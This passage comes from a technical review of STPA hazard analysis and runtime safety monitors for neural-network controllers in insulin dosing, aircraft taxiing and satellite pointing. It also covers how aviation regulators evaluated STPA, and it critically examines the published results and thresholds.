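4. The response is to increase insulin, and it has a deadline, t_s. This gives a second formula, G(context → F increase), in which F carries the time limit [0, t_s].
5. The threshold β₁ defines "low" insulin on board. Analysts can't get it from the sentence, so they fit it to data.

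Suppose the target is 120 mg/dL and β₁ is 1.5 units. A patient's glucose is 165 mg/dL and rising by 3 mg/dL per cycle, insulin on board is 1 unit and falling, and the controller cuts the dose. The cut violates the rule immediately. At this rate glucose will pass 180 mg/dL in 25 minutes, and t_s must be much shorter than that because injected insulin acts slowly. If β₁ were 0.8 units, the monitor would not flag the cut until insulin on board fell further, and if it were 3 units, the monitor would flag many harmless cuts.

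*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) writes the second formula differently, using the operator S ("since") to require that the increase come within t_s of the context beginning. Under the usual definition of S, that formula would fail for any patient who was not already in the context at the start. The implication above avoids this.

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) introduced the fitted thresholds. The researchers injected faults into simulated systems, recorded which runs became hazardous, and fitted the thresholds to those records. They compared their monitor with others based on medical guidelines, a predictive model, the same rules without fitted thresholds, and machine learning (a decision tree and two kinds of neural network). Their monitor's F1 score, which penalizes both missed hazards and false alarms,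 was up to 1.4 times as high as the other monitors'. It gave about two hours' warning, but its corrections prevented only 54% of the hazards.

### From a rule to a dose

A rule such as "increase insulin" doesn't specify a dose, so KnowSafe uses machine learning to estimate one. A pair of neural networks predicts the patient's state two hours and half an hour ahead. If a predicted state is outside the safe range, a planning algorithm finds a path back to the target, and another network calculates the doses needed to follow it. This last network is trained with a penalty for violating the STPA rules. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues had earlier combined rules and learning in a similar way in *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, and had extended the method to driving.

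The neural networks here are in the monitor and the controller is a conventional program, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The training penalty does not rule out a forbidden dose, but the designers could check every dose against the formulas before it reaches the pump, as Zhou and colleagues mention.

They tested KnowSafe on 20 virtual patients, with 882 fault scenarios for each. The faults froze, shifted or replaced the glucose value inside the controller, or its insulin output. Of the 17,640 runs, 6,545 became hazardous without a monitor. The researchers repeated these with KnowSafe and several alternatives:

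| Monitor | Hazards prevented | Runs with glucose below 54 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| KnowSafe | 92.8% | 0 |
| A single network that computes the dose | 85.4% | 39 |
| KnowSafe's design without the rules | 52.7% | 66 |
| The rules without learning | 50.9% | 370 |
| A model of the patient's physiology | 21.1% | 716 |

The last column shows the number of severe cases, which can cause seizures or coma. The rules alone and the networks alone each prevented about half the hazards. The rules gave the right direction but not the right amount, and the networks gave precise doses that sometimes broke the rules.

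Apart from its false alarms, the single network did almost as well as KnowSafe. It intervened in 96.9% of the runs that would have been harmless and made 21.3% of them hazardous, while KnowSafe intervened in 5.4% and made none hazardous. The plain rules raised more false alarms than the learned design without rules, but created far fewer new hazards.

The 5.4% false-alarm rate was measured on the 11,095 of 17,640 runs that were not hazardous. Each of those runs still contained a fault, so 5.4% is not the rate a patient would experience. The rate on an ordinary night without a fault could be lower, and it matters more for whether patients would keep the monitor switched on.

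Warning time can mislead in the same way. The single network warned earliest because it raised alarms throughout most runs. The learned design without rules warned about as early as KnowSafe but prevented far fewer hazards.

KnowSafe's two-hour forecast also misestimated the time remaining, typically by about three minutes in one patient simulator and ten in the other. The planned recovery is supposed to be shorter than the time remaining. But for hazards found by the half-hour forecast, the average plan lasted 50 minutes in one simulator and 75 in the other, so the planner cannot have always followed the published constraint if the published averages are correct.

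### From simulated patients to real ones

Each run lasted 12.5 hours, roughly one night, and the virtual patients neither ate nor exercised. The rules define the context by glucose, insulin on board and their rates of change. The monitor therefore cannot distinguish a patient who is about to run from one who is about to sleep, and it can respond only once glucose starts to change. The analysts would have to add exercise to the context and find a way to detect it.

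Zhou and colleagues could not safely try the corrections on real patients, but they tested the predictions on two sets of patient recordings, with typical errors of 6.35 and 7.69 mg/dL. An error of that size can make a future glucose reading of 65 mg/dL look like 72, which is inside the safe range. The recordings contained too few hazards to test anything else. The networks also need retraining when the patient's physiology or the system's configuration changes.

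Results can differ between groups of patients even in simulation. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) tested another STL-based monitor for type 1 diabetes on simulated adults, adolescents and children, with ten patients in each group. The average number of hazards fell in all three groups, but the drop was statistically significant only for adults. A result for adults should therefore not be assumed to hold for children, though a sample of ten is too small to show that the monitor fails for them.

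KnowSafe also depends on a correct glucose reading. The injected faults corrupted the value inside the controller, but the monitor still received the true one. When the researchers attacked the sensor and had the monitor reconstruct the readings from earlier data, prevention fell from 92.8% to 88.7%. That test assumed that a separate detector had noticed the attack.

### Monitors for learned controllers

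Recent work on learned controllers has developed the parts of such a monitor separately. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to an insulin-dosing algorithm trained by reinforcement learning, which a Canadian team was developing for the artificial pancreas. The lead author met two reinforcement-learning researchers monthly for eight months to understand the system. The three authors found that the steps of STPA still apply but need adapting because such algorithms are opaque. They produced an analysis and a set of guidelines but did not build a monitor from them.

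*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surrounds a learned controller with simple rules. The simulation blocks a large dose of insulin, called a bolus, when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL or the last bolus was less than an hour ago. The glucose rule has the form G(c → ¬a), but its context c is very crude because it uses only the current reading, so the rule allows a full dose at 75 mg/dL even when glucose is falling. The rules in KnowSafe also use the glucose trend and the insulin already on board, so they could flag the dose as unsafe before the patient reaches 70 mg/dL.

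For a drone, even the command is hard to define. In one UCA that Senczyszyn and colleagues derived for their delivery drone, the network fails to provide "obstacle avoidance" when the drone approaches an obstacle. The network doesn't output such a command; it only sets the drone's motion from moment to moment. A programmer would have to decide what counts as avoidance, for example a turn that keeps the predicted path at least 0.25 metres from the obstacle. The insulin monitors also have to turn a dose into "increase" or "decrease", but they only need to compare it with the previous dose.

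Senczyszyn and colleagues intend their wind limits to inform runtime monitors, but leave the monitors to future work. They warn that protective wrappers of this kind struggle with behaviour that nobody anticipated during design. Every monitor derived from unsafe control actions has this limitation. For example, nobody could write a rule against the XQ-58A's widening rolls before thinking of that pattern.

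The thresholds may not carry over either. The insulin researchers fitted theirs to runs in which a conventional controller had gone wrong, and a neural network might bring a patient into combinations of glucose and insulin that those runs never contained. The rule "do not decrease insulin when glucose is high and rising and little insulin is on board" would still be right, but engineers would have to refit the threshold β₁ with the network in the loop, and again after any retraining that changed the network's behavior.

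## Camera-guided taxiing and satellite pointing: monitoring the network itself

A monitor that keeps an aircraft on a runway needs to know where the aircraft is. If a neural network estimates the position from camera images, that estimate may be wrong. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls the true state s and the network's estimate s_est, and the two are sure to match only if the network is perfect. A monitor that relies on s_est has the same weakness as one that relies on the warehouse robot's world state.

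Engineers can give the monitor another source of position data or have it check whether the network is reliable in the present conditions. Researchers have tried both approaches on aircraft that taxi by camera, and have tried the network check with data from a satellite.

### Steering by a wing camera

Boeing's experimental network TaxiNet receives images from a forward-facing camera on an aircraft's right wing. It outputs the cross-track error (the sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline). According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

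*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (Yuning He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) analyses a system of this kind in a flight simulator. A simple conventional controller uses the network's two numbers to steer while the aircraft rolls at a low, constant speed. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) adds a second network and a fuller set of rules for the monitor.

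The search for failures used a statistical tool called SYSAI. It runs the simulator, models which conditions lead to failure, and chooses the next run to improve that model most, especially near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. This saves a great deal of time. Each run takes about three minutes, so testing every combination of ten values for each of four conditions would take 10,000 runs, or about three weeks.

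| Condition | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| Aircraft must stay within 30 feet of the centreline, from varied starting positions | Almost no runs succeeded |
| Limit of 40 feet | About half succeeded |
| Limit of 50 feet | All succeeded |
| Different times of day, limit of 40 feet | Success was satisfactory only from about 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. |
| A dirt spot on the lens | Harmless in many places, but a high risk near the horizon or the front wheel |

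The developers had trained the network on images from 9 a.m. Images from earlier in the morning were too dark for it, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow lay across the runway in the camera's view.

With the 40-foot limit, runs that started left of the centreline succeeded much more often than runs that started on the right. He and colleagues suggest the training data, the controller or the camera's position as possible reasons. The camera's position is plausible, since *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) points out that a taxiing network receives different images at equal distances left and right of the centreline. The paper also compared a camera-guided aircraft with one that always knew its position, and found that the camera network caused extra violations mainly near the runway's edges, where there is least room for error.

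Forty feet is about 12 metres, eight times Boeing's figure, although many of these runs started away from the centreline. A safe limit has to be based on the widths of the runway and the landing gear, not on the success rates. The analysis can then show how often the network would exceed that limit.

### Rules for the monitor

The monitor, called R2U2, checks rules in temporal logic once a second and controls a switch. The switch can select either of the two networks or a conventional fallback, such as stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator. He and Schumann list 28 rules, of which these are typical:

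| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| ES-01 | The system operates only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. |
| SC-01 | The network's outputs stay within a reasonable range |
| PC-01, PC-02 | The outputs neither freeze nor jump about |
| SS-06 | An aircraft near the right edge does not keep heading right, for example for 10 seconds |
| FS-05 | Network 2 takes over from network 1 when dirt appears in certain parts of the image |
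| RTA-01 | The switch does not go back and forth too often |

The dirt rule shows what the statistical analysis contributes. R2U2 compares the spot's location with a map of the risky areas and waits to see whether the spot persists, whereas a conservative monitor would shut the network down for any spot above a certain size. Network 1 is better overall, but network 2 is less sensitive to dirt.

Other rules look too permissive. ES-01 allows operation until 2:30 p.m., although the later paper found that performance drops after 2 p.m. and the earlier one found it satisfactory only until about 1 p.m. The time of day is also a poor substitute for the Sun's position, because the shadow at a given hour depends on the season and the runway's direction.

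The 10 seconds in SS-06 are a long time for an aircraft near the edge. At 5 metres per second, the top speed in the earlier paper, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees to the right moves sideways at 5 × sin 10°, or 0.87 metres per second, so in 10 seconds it drifts another 8.7 metres.

The rules can also contradict each other. One requires network 1 when the aircraft is well to the right of the centreline, because network 2 makes large errors there. If dirt appears in a risky part of the image while the aircraft is there, FS-05 requires network 2. The fallback would probably be safer than either network, but the published rules include no order of precedence.

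Both papers analyse the networks in simulation and specify the monitor. Neither reports how often the monitor missed a bad estimate or raised a false alarm, so there is only indirect evidence that it would keep the aircraft on the runway.

### A monitor that trusts the network's position

SS-06 has a deeper problem than its time limit, because it takes the aircraft's position and heading from the network. Suppose the aircraft is drifting right while the network places it slightly left of the centreline. The controller steers further right, and SS-06 doesn't detect the error. SC-01, PC-01 and PC-02 also miss it if the false position changes smoothly and stays within the normal range. The rules for choosing between the networks use the same position estimate, so the monitor may even select network 2, which performs worse to the right of the centreline.

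Rule SS-05 requires the network's output to agree with a separate navigation source, such as GPS, when the system starts. No rule requires this comparison again during the run.

He and Schumann derive their safety rules from a risk analysis and take the failure rules from fault trees and FMEA. They do not mention STPA. The chain below is an illustration of what STPA could add and does not come from their work:

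| Step | Illustrative result |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The aircraft leaves the runway's paved surface while taxiing |
| UCA | The steering controller commands a right turn when the aircraft is already right of the centreline and close to the edge |
| Loss scenario | The aircraft's shadow leads the network to place it left of the centreline. The controller and the monitor both use that position |
| Requirement | Throughout the run, the monitor must compare the network's position with one that does not depend on the camera, and must stop the aircraft before a disagreement can carry it off the pavement |

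Designers still have to quantify the requirement. Suppose the monitor acts when the positions have differed by 3 metres for 2 seconds, the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is on the centreline, and the aircraft drifts at 0.87 metres per second. After the difference reaches 3 metres, the aircraft drifts another 1.7 metres before the monitor acts. If it then brakes at 1 m/s², it rolls 12.5 metres forward and 2.2 metres sideways before it stops, 6.9 metres from the centreline. An error of 2 metres in the navigation source could raise that to 8.9 metres, and the runway must be wide enough to allow for this.

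### Collins Aerospace's separate position estimates

A team at the avionics company Collins Aerospace had already built a taxiing monitor with its own position estimates. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three estimates. One adds up the velocity measured by GPS, another finds the painted centreline with conventional image processing, and the third adds up measured accelerations. The monitor uses the estimate with the highest confidence to predict where the aircraft would stop, then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt.

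A low speed shortens the braking distance and gives the network more time to recover. It also avoids needless stops, which would leave the aircraft blocking the runway.

The team tested the monitor on deliberately badly trained networks. It trained one network only on morning images and had it steer at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. The monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both demonstrations. The Assured Autonomy project page describes the same approach as a learning component with a simulated defect, on a Boeing taxiing platform. Because the team chose the faults, these demonstrations do not measure how often the monitor misses failures.

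The three estimates are different but not fully independent. The image-processing estimate can reset the GPS position, and the acceleration estimate starts from whichever of the other two is better. If a shadow or an old painted line causes an image-processing error, that error can spread to the other two estimates. The acceleration estimate also quickly becomes inaccurate when it runs alone. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts the position off by half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

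Cofer's design also checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. It uses this check to decide when the network may resume after a slowdown or halt.

### Images unlike the training data

Checks of this kind have developed in separate research communities, and their names overlap. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort them by what they detect:

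- An **operating-conditions check** detects that the aircraft is somewhere the designers did not intend the network to work, such as too far from the runway.
- An **unfamiliar-input check** detects an image that differs from the training data, even though the operating conditions are acceptable.
- A **model-error check** looks in the network's internal values or outputs for signs that this particular network is making a mistake.

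Three simple checks were built for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The operating-conditions check uses the aircraft's position and attitude. The unfamiliar-input check measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects extreme values. The model-error check records the ranges of the network's internal values when the network finds the runway correctly, and rejects values outside those ranges.

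To test the last two, they altered 2,212 images with fog, blur, noise and other defects at three levels of severity. The aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same, so the operating-conditions check could not detect these changes.

A familiarity check will reject some good estimates and accept some bad ones, because the network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. If the threshold for each of the four image properties rejects 1% of ordinary images, and the properties vary independently, the check will reject about 4% overall. At one image a second, that is a false alarm every 25 seconds on average, unless the monitor requires several rejections in a row.

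Such a simple check could miss the aircraft's shadow, which darkens only part of the image and may leave the average brightness normal.

The network's own confidence is a poor warning here too, as it was with the warehouse worker in the yellow vest. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use the known shape of the runway instead. Their network locates the runway's four corners in an image and estimates its error for each. The monitor finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit those corners, calculates where the corners would appear from that position and attitude, and rejects the result if the calculated corners are too far from the ones the network located.

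In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could produce such an image, so the fit was poor. When the researchers introduced the same error into all their validation images, the test clearly separated the cases with the error from the ordinary ones.

Four corners provide eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude take six numbers to describe, which leaves only two independent checks. An error that moves all the corners together can therefore match a different aircraft position perfectly, and Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect a fault when the errors are perfectly correlated. A slightly misaligned camera could cause such an error, as could a network that picks out a parallel runway of the same size.

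The monitor's logic also needs checking. The published algorithm rejects probability densities above its threshold, so it would reject the best fits and accept the worst. The surrounding text describes the correct test, which rejects large differences.

### A satellite that turned away from the Sun

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in orbit of a neural-network controller trained by reinforcement learning. The network chose where a small satellite should point, and the satellite's conventional control system carried out the turns. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

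Before the flight, the team ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation, ten tests with the network on the flight processor, and eight tests that added the satellite's control hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in calculating the pointing commands. They also showed that the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

During the flight, the Sun moved towards the target direction and the network turned the sensor away. The sensor stayed more than 45 degrees from the Sun, but at about 1,250 seconds it was no longer within 30 degrees of the target.

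A watchdog program called BetterNet uses the values inside the network to predict whether the network will meet both pointing requirements. The team fitted it to simulation data. On the flight data, the performance it predicted for the network began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the sensor missed the pointing requirement.

BetterNet also calculates how unusual the situation is. That score stayed low when the satellite failed to meet a requirement in familiar conditions, so a check for unfamiliar inputs alone would have given no warning.

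The result is promising but limited. Hobbs and colleagues fitted the watchdog and evaluated it on mission data, but they do not report that it ran aboard the satellite or could change a command. They leave the performance of the runtime assurance to a later publication, so the paper does not show whether the runtime assurance had to intervene. They also give no alarm threshold, and an alarm would have come some time after the prediction began to fall. A single event is too little data to estimate how often the watchdog would raise false alarms.

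The network may not have caused the loss of pointing, either. If the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target, no controller can meet both requirements, because even pointing the full 30 degrees allowed from the target, on the side away from the Sun, leaves the satellite less than 45 degrees from the Sun. The satellite's computer could predict this conflict from the orbit alone. In the frame of reference used for the target, the Sun moves by up to about 23 degrees in 350 seconds, so a simple forecast of its position would be a good comparison for the watchdog. If the Sun never came within 15 degrees of the target, the network lost the target unnecessarily, and the watchdog's warning would be stronger evidence about the network's reliability.

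The paper does not mention STPA. An STPA of the satellite would record both requirements as constraints and expose the conflict between them before flight. The designers could then specify that avoiding the Sun takes precedence and that the satellite must warn its operators when it has to abandon the target.

### Developers as controllers

All these monitors check for the effects of gaps in training. Analysts can also use STPA to examine how the gaps arise, by treating developers as controllers and training as the process they control.

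Crombie and Byrne's *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (2023) presents two examples from The Aerospace Corporation, the research organisation that also led the satellite test. One is a proposed system that uses a neural network to find faint objects in infrared images of space. Monitors check the network's input images and its results, but the monitors also need training and tuning. The analysis showed that the developers would need tools to examine the monitors' statistics alongside the images.

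That analysis focused on technical faults. Their fuller example covers the development of a system that searches staff reports for business risks. In one of its 13 control loops, the controller is the model's developer, the command is the set of tuning criteria, and the feedback is the training results. The developer's process model contains the system's required false-alarm rate and the rate the model has achieved. The full analysis led to more than 100 proposed safeguards, including checks on the choice of training data and the data the system receives in use.

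Some of the listed hazards, such as flawed model logic, name a component or a cause, which the *STPA Handbook* advises against. The control loop is still useful and transfers easily to the taxiing network. For example, a UCA occurs if the developer approves the network for afternoon use when its training images contain no aircraft shadows. A possible loss scenario is that the test images also came from 9 a.m., so the network scored well. The resulting requirement is for test images to cover every hour at which the system may operate. Unlike a monitor, this requirement removes the cause before the aircraft moves.

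In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers and found that only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. They propose DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and for the layers inside the network.

The example is an emergency braking system controlled by a network trained by reinforcement learning. In UCA-1, the developer provides an incomplete reward function, such as one that omits a secondary goal. The network then learns to maximise a reward that does not cover everything the car must do, and may brake wrongly on the road. In UCA-2, the developer chooses the wrong training settings.

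Qi and colleagues write that ordinary STPA cannot identify such UCAs without modelling development. That is true of the UCAs themselves, but an analyst can find the same problem as a loss scenario. In the Have Leash analysis, a scenario in which training ignored the safety constraints led directly to a requirement for training penalties. The advantage of the extra loops is that they show who decides on the reward and what feedback that person receives.

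The analysis of layers is less convincing. One UCA is that a layer examines the image too coarsely, which is a design flaw rather than a command in a context. The requirements for another UCA include adding varied training data and reusing past experience during training. These are common practices in machine learning, and a tester could not use them to determine when the car was safe enough. The UCAs and requirements may also have to change when the network's design changes, whereas the black-box analysis of the XQ-58A stayed valid after retraining.

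Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than STPA, but also more complex and time-consuming. They do not report hazard counts or hours to support the comparison.

### When both kinds of monitor fail

A monitor of the vehicle's state and a monitor of the network's reliability miss different things:

| Situation | Monitor of vehicle state | Monitor of network reliability |
|---|---|---|
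| The steering jams while the network is correct | Detects the drift | Finds nothing wrong |
| Dirt covers an important part of the image | Detects it only after the aircraft drifts | Can warn before the aircraft drifts |
| An image is unfamiliar but the estimate is correct | Correctly stays silent | May raise a false alarm |
| The network is wrong on a familiar image | Detects it if it has another source of position | An unfamiliar-input check misses it; a model-error check may not |
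| The camera is out of line and is the only source of position | Misses it | Probably misses it |

Using both therefore covers more faults than using either alone, but the gain depends on how often one cause makes both fail. Suppose a network makes a serious error on one image in 1,000, and its monitor misses one error in 100. If the misses are independent of the error's cause, an undetected error occurs once in 100,000 images. If half the errors come from afternoon shadows and the monitor misses all of those, the rate is at least one in 2,000, or 50 times as high.

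The camera is the most obvious shared cause of failure. Two networks that use the same camera provide little protection against a bent mount, just as the shared position reports in formation flight could cause errors in both the wingman's network and its filter. Training data can also be a shared cause. If developers use only morning images to train the network and to set the monitor's thresholds, both may be unreliable in the afternoon. The satellite's watchdog was also trained on simulations, so an effect missing from both those simulations and the network's training could cause errors in both at once.

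Engineers can look for these causes in the control structure by tracing each monitor's inputs to a sensor and each threshold to a data set. They have to trace the fallback the same way. If the monitor correctly rejects network 1 because of a shadow and switches to network 2, the aircraft still depends on the camera image that contains the shadow.

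## How aviation authorities evaluated STPA, and the objections to it

Most of the analyses described so far came from people who had already chosen STPA. Aviation authorities need to know whether it finds dangers that their accepted methods miss. Staff from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the Brazilian regulator ANAC, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and NASA tried it on real systems. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) report in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* that the participants strongly favoured the method.

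### Projects on real systems

The group consisted of about 20 FAA specialists and experts from the other organisations. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. They learned STPA in meetings and workshops, then applied it to systems that had already completed the standard safety process. They then compared their findings with the accepted assessments and with problems discovered in operation. Neither the participants nor the original teams knew about those problems when they did their analyses.

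The participants found flaws in design, requirements, human interactions and operations that the original teams had overlooked. In the closing survey, all said that STPA is a stronger way to identify assumptions about people and automation. More than two thirds agreed on each question. About 70 other FAA staff had given similar answers after three earlier classes.

Withholding the operational problems was the best feature of the evaluation, because participants could not work back from a known accident. But Thomas and Van Houdt do not name the systems, count the flaws or say how many of the participants' findings proved unimportant. Whoever chose the systems presumably knew what had gone wrong with them and could have steered the discussion unintentionally. The evaluation also had no comparison group. The participants were reviewing finished designs that were new to them, and any second review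 might have found some of the flaws. A fairer test would give another group the same number of hours to analyze the systems with fault trees.

The survey results are opinions, and the authors are not neutral. John Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and John Van Houdt was one of the project's two FAA sponsors. However, early participants wrote the survey questions before they had studied STPA, so the questions were not written to fit the results. Participants answered for themselves, not for their agencies, and the report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that nobody applied STPA to a full certification project.

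### The 737 MAX and an engine controller

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. The participants discussed how the aircraft's development and safety assessment had missed the flaws. Most concluded that STPA would catch such problems more reliably than current practice. The discussions ran longer than planned and some participants missed part of them, but the survey question went to everyone.

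By then they all knew what had caused the crashes, so their answers are weak evidence about what an analyst would have found beforehand. Thomas and Van Houdt mention that some regulators and industry groups used STPA to identify the aircraft's weaknesses before receiving the investigators' findings. That would be much better evidence, but Thomas and Van Houdt give no details.

An engine controller provides a stronger case because the analysis came before the incidents. In 2014 Rolls-Royce presented an STPA of a controller that had already passed its safety reviews and flown for two years. The analysis found 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour and a single condition that could defeat several protections at once, and it led to late design changes. Other aircraft later received controllers that had the same intended functions but were developed without STPA. On two occasions these controllers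 shut down both engines in operation, in the way the analysis had described. The manufacturer's changes after the second shutdown matched those STPA had produced years before.

The account depends on Thomas's judgement that the controllers were equivalent and that the events matched the scenarios. It also doesn't show how many of the other causes would ever have caused problems. Even so, a prediction that comes true in service is harder to dismiss than survey results.

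The engine controller is one of 60 aviation uses of STPA that Thomas and Van Houdt summarise. Only one summary mentions artificial intelligence, and none mentions a neural network. No summary reports a danger that an older method found and STPA missed, although Montes's comparison contained one, the minimum height above the ground. The list is a selection, and people who tried STPA and gave it up had little reason to publish.

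### Counting requirements and minutes

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system). The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis.

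| Method | Share of all the requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% more time, so it produced only about 10% more requirements per minute. The STPA groups came close to the two-hour limit and might have found more requirements with more time.

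The shares in the second column add up to 100%, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner seem to have added the lists together without removing requirements that appeared on more than one. If so, the column measures how much each method produced, not how much of the real danger it caught. The comparison of requirement types avoids this problem but has another, because they took some of the types from Leveson's own list of control flaws.

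Other comparisons had mixed results. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on the same forward collision-avoidance system and found similar results. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) found that combining STPA with its security extension could take longer than using a method descended from FMEA, but could also help analysts find more hazards. The defence company L3Harris reported in 2020 that STPA identified relevant hazards six times as fast as standard techniques. Experience may explain part of the difference, since the Stuttgart students were beginners.

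The largest reported gap comes from a 2017 study by MIT and the US Air Force, which Thomas and Van Houdt summarise. Separate expert teams analysed a drone that detects and avoids other aircraft. One used STPA and the other used functional hazard assessment (FHA), in which engineers list what a system must do and rate the effects of each function failing. The study sorted dangerous failures of coordination into nine categories. FHA missed five categories entirely, which held about 45% of the known scenarios, and it missed 55% of the scenarios in the other four. It therefore found about a quarter of the total. But the categories came from work to extend STPA to coordination, which may have favoured STPA in the comparison.

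This evidence supports the claim that STPA often finds more than the older methods, especially where software and people interact, and that beginners need longer to do it. It does not support Leveson and Thomas's stronger claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more. An engineer who replaced FMEA entirely with STPA would be relying on that stronger claim.

### STPA gives no probabilities

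Certification rules set numerical limits on how often a catastrophic failure may occur, and STPA produces no numbers to compare with them. Its defenders answer that estimates of failure probability are often unsound. Engineers lack failure rates for software, and new technology lacks the operating history needed to calculate them. A participant in the five-agency evaluation also objected that assigning a probability to human performance is misleading because it ignores context.

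That answer is right for much of the software, but not for the whole aircraft. Sensors, processors and power supplies fail at measurable rates, and a runtime monitor needs all of them. Engineers can use STPA to find out which combinations matter and a fault tree to calculate the hardware's share. If the STPA shows that the network and the monitor share a position sensor, for example, engineers can't multiply the two failure rates in the fault tree as though they were independent.

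### Nothing proves that the analysis is complete

The handbook calls its list of four UCA types provably complete, but this applies only to commands in the analysts' diagram. No proof shows that the analysts have included every controller or thought of every way a command could go wrong. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that nobody can verify before deployment that a safety analysis has found every danger, because some failures become known only through accidents.

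FMEA and fault trees have the same limitation. STPA's structure does make some omissions easy to see, such as the missing row for needless action by the RTA in the Have Leash tables. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios too, partly so that reviewers can check them for gaps. But structure does not help reviewers notice a controller that the analysis left out, because the tables have no cells for it.

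### Results depend on the analysts

Siddique writes that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system, so STPA isn't the only method whose results depend on the analyst. The problem may still affect STPA more, because it needs a good deal of expert guidance. Thomas and Van Houdt write that success is limited without training, practice and a qualified facilitator, normally someone with years of experience leading large, successful STPA projects.

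In reply to the objection, they also report a test in which researchers gave the engine controller to several practitioners with standard STPA training. The practitioners consistently found the critical flaws that teams using standard methods had overlooked. This is the right kind of test, though the evidence again comes from Thomas's own work.

The need for a good facilitator makes STPA's record harder to judge. If supporters credit the method when a project succeeds and blame the facilitator when one fails, no result could count against it. To test the method, evaluators would have to decide in advance which facilitators are qualified, then count every project those facilitators lead. Thomas and Young audited the failing government project against the published standard for STPA. An outsider can at least use that standard to check, before anyone knows how well the system performs, whether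 a team followed the method.

### The tables are long and repetitive

Montes's analysis of Have Raider produced more than eight UCAs for every precaution. Reviewers who face hundreds of similar rows may stop reading closely, and the copied errors in the Have Leash tables suggest that analysts also lose attention when writing them.

Analysts can keep the tables shorter by starting with broad commands and adding detail only where a danger depends on it. They can also rank the rows, and *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) proposes a way to do this, with electric vertical take-off aircraft as its case. Ranking saves effort, but analysts must judge which dangers are severe or likely, and people judge familiar dangers more easily. The XQ-58A's widening rolls might have ranked low before anybody worked out that the limiters would not stop them.

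### How often the network errs

STPA can show that a network's command would be unsafe in a given context, but not how often the network will give that command. The arithmetic shows that this rate matters even under RTA, although the usual reply is that it does not because the monitor catches the error.

Suppose a certifier allows one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours, and the network gives a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours. The monitor may then miss at most one dangerous command in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3 million trials without a miss. If the network gave a dangerous command every hour, the monitor could miss at most one in a billion, and testers would need about 3 billion such trials.

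Testers would have to feed dangerous commands to the monitor deliberately, mostly in simulation, because waiting for 3 million of them to occur naturally, at one per 1,000 hours, would take 3 billion flight hours. They would also have to show that the simulated cases resemble the ones the network would produce. STPA helps most at this step, because its UCAs and loss scenarios describe the contexts to simulate. A mathematical proof could replace many of the trials, but only for conditions in which its assumptions hold.

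The draft revision of ASTM F3269, the industry standard for runtime assurance, places most of the assurance burden on the parts around the complex controller: the monitor, the recovery function and the component that checks their input data. A certifier would therefore want evidence about all three, as well as an estimate of the network's error rate and a limit on needless interventions. Harmful interventions by the monitor need a separate limit, because a better detection rate does not reduce them.

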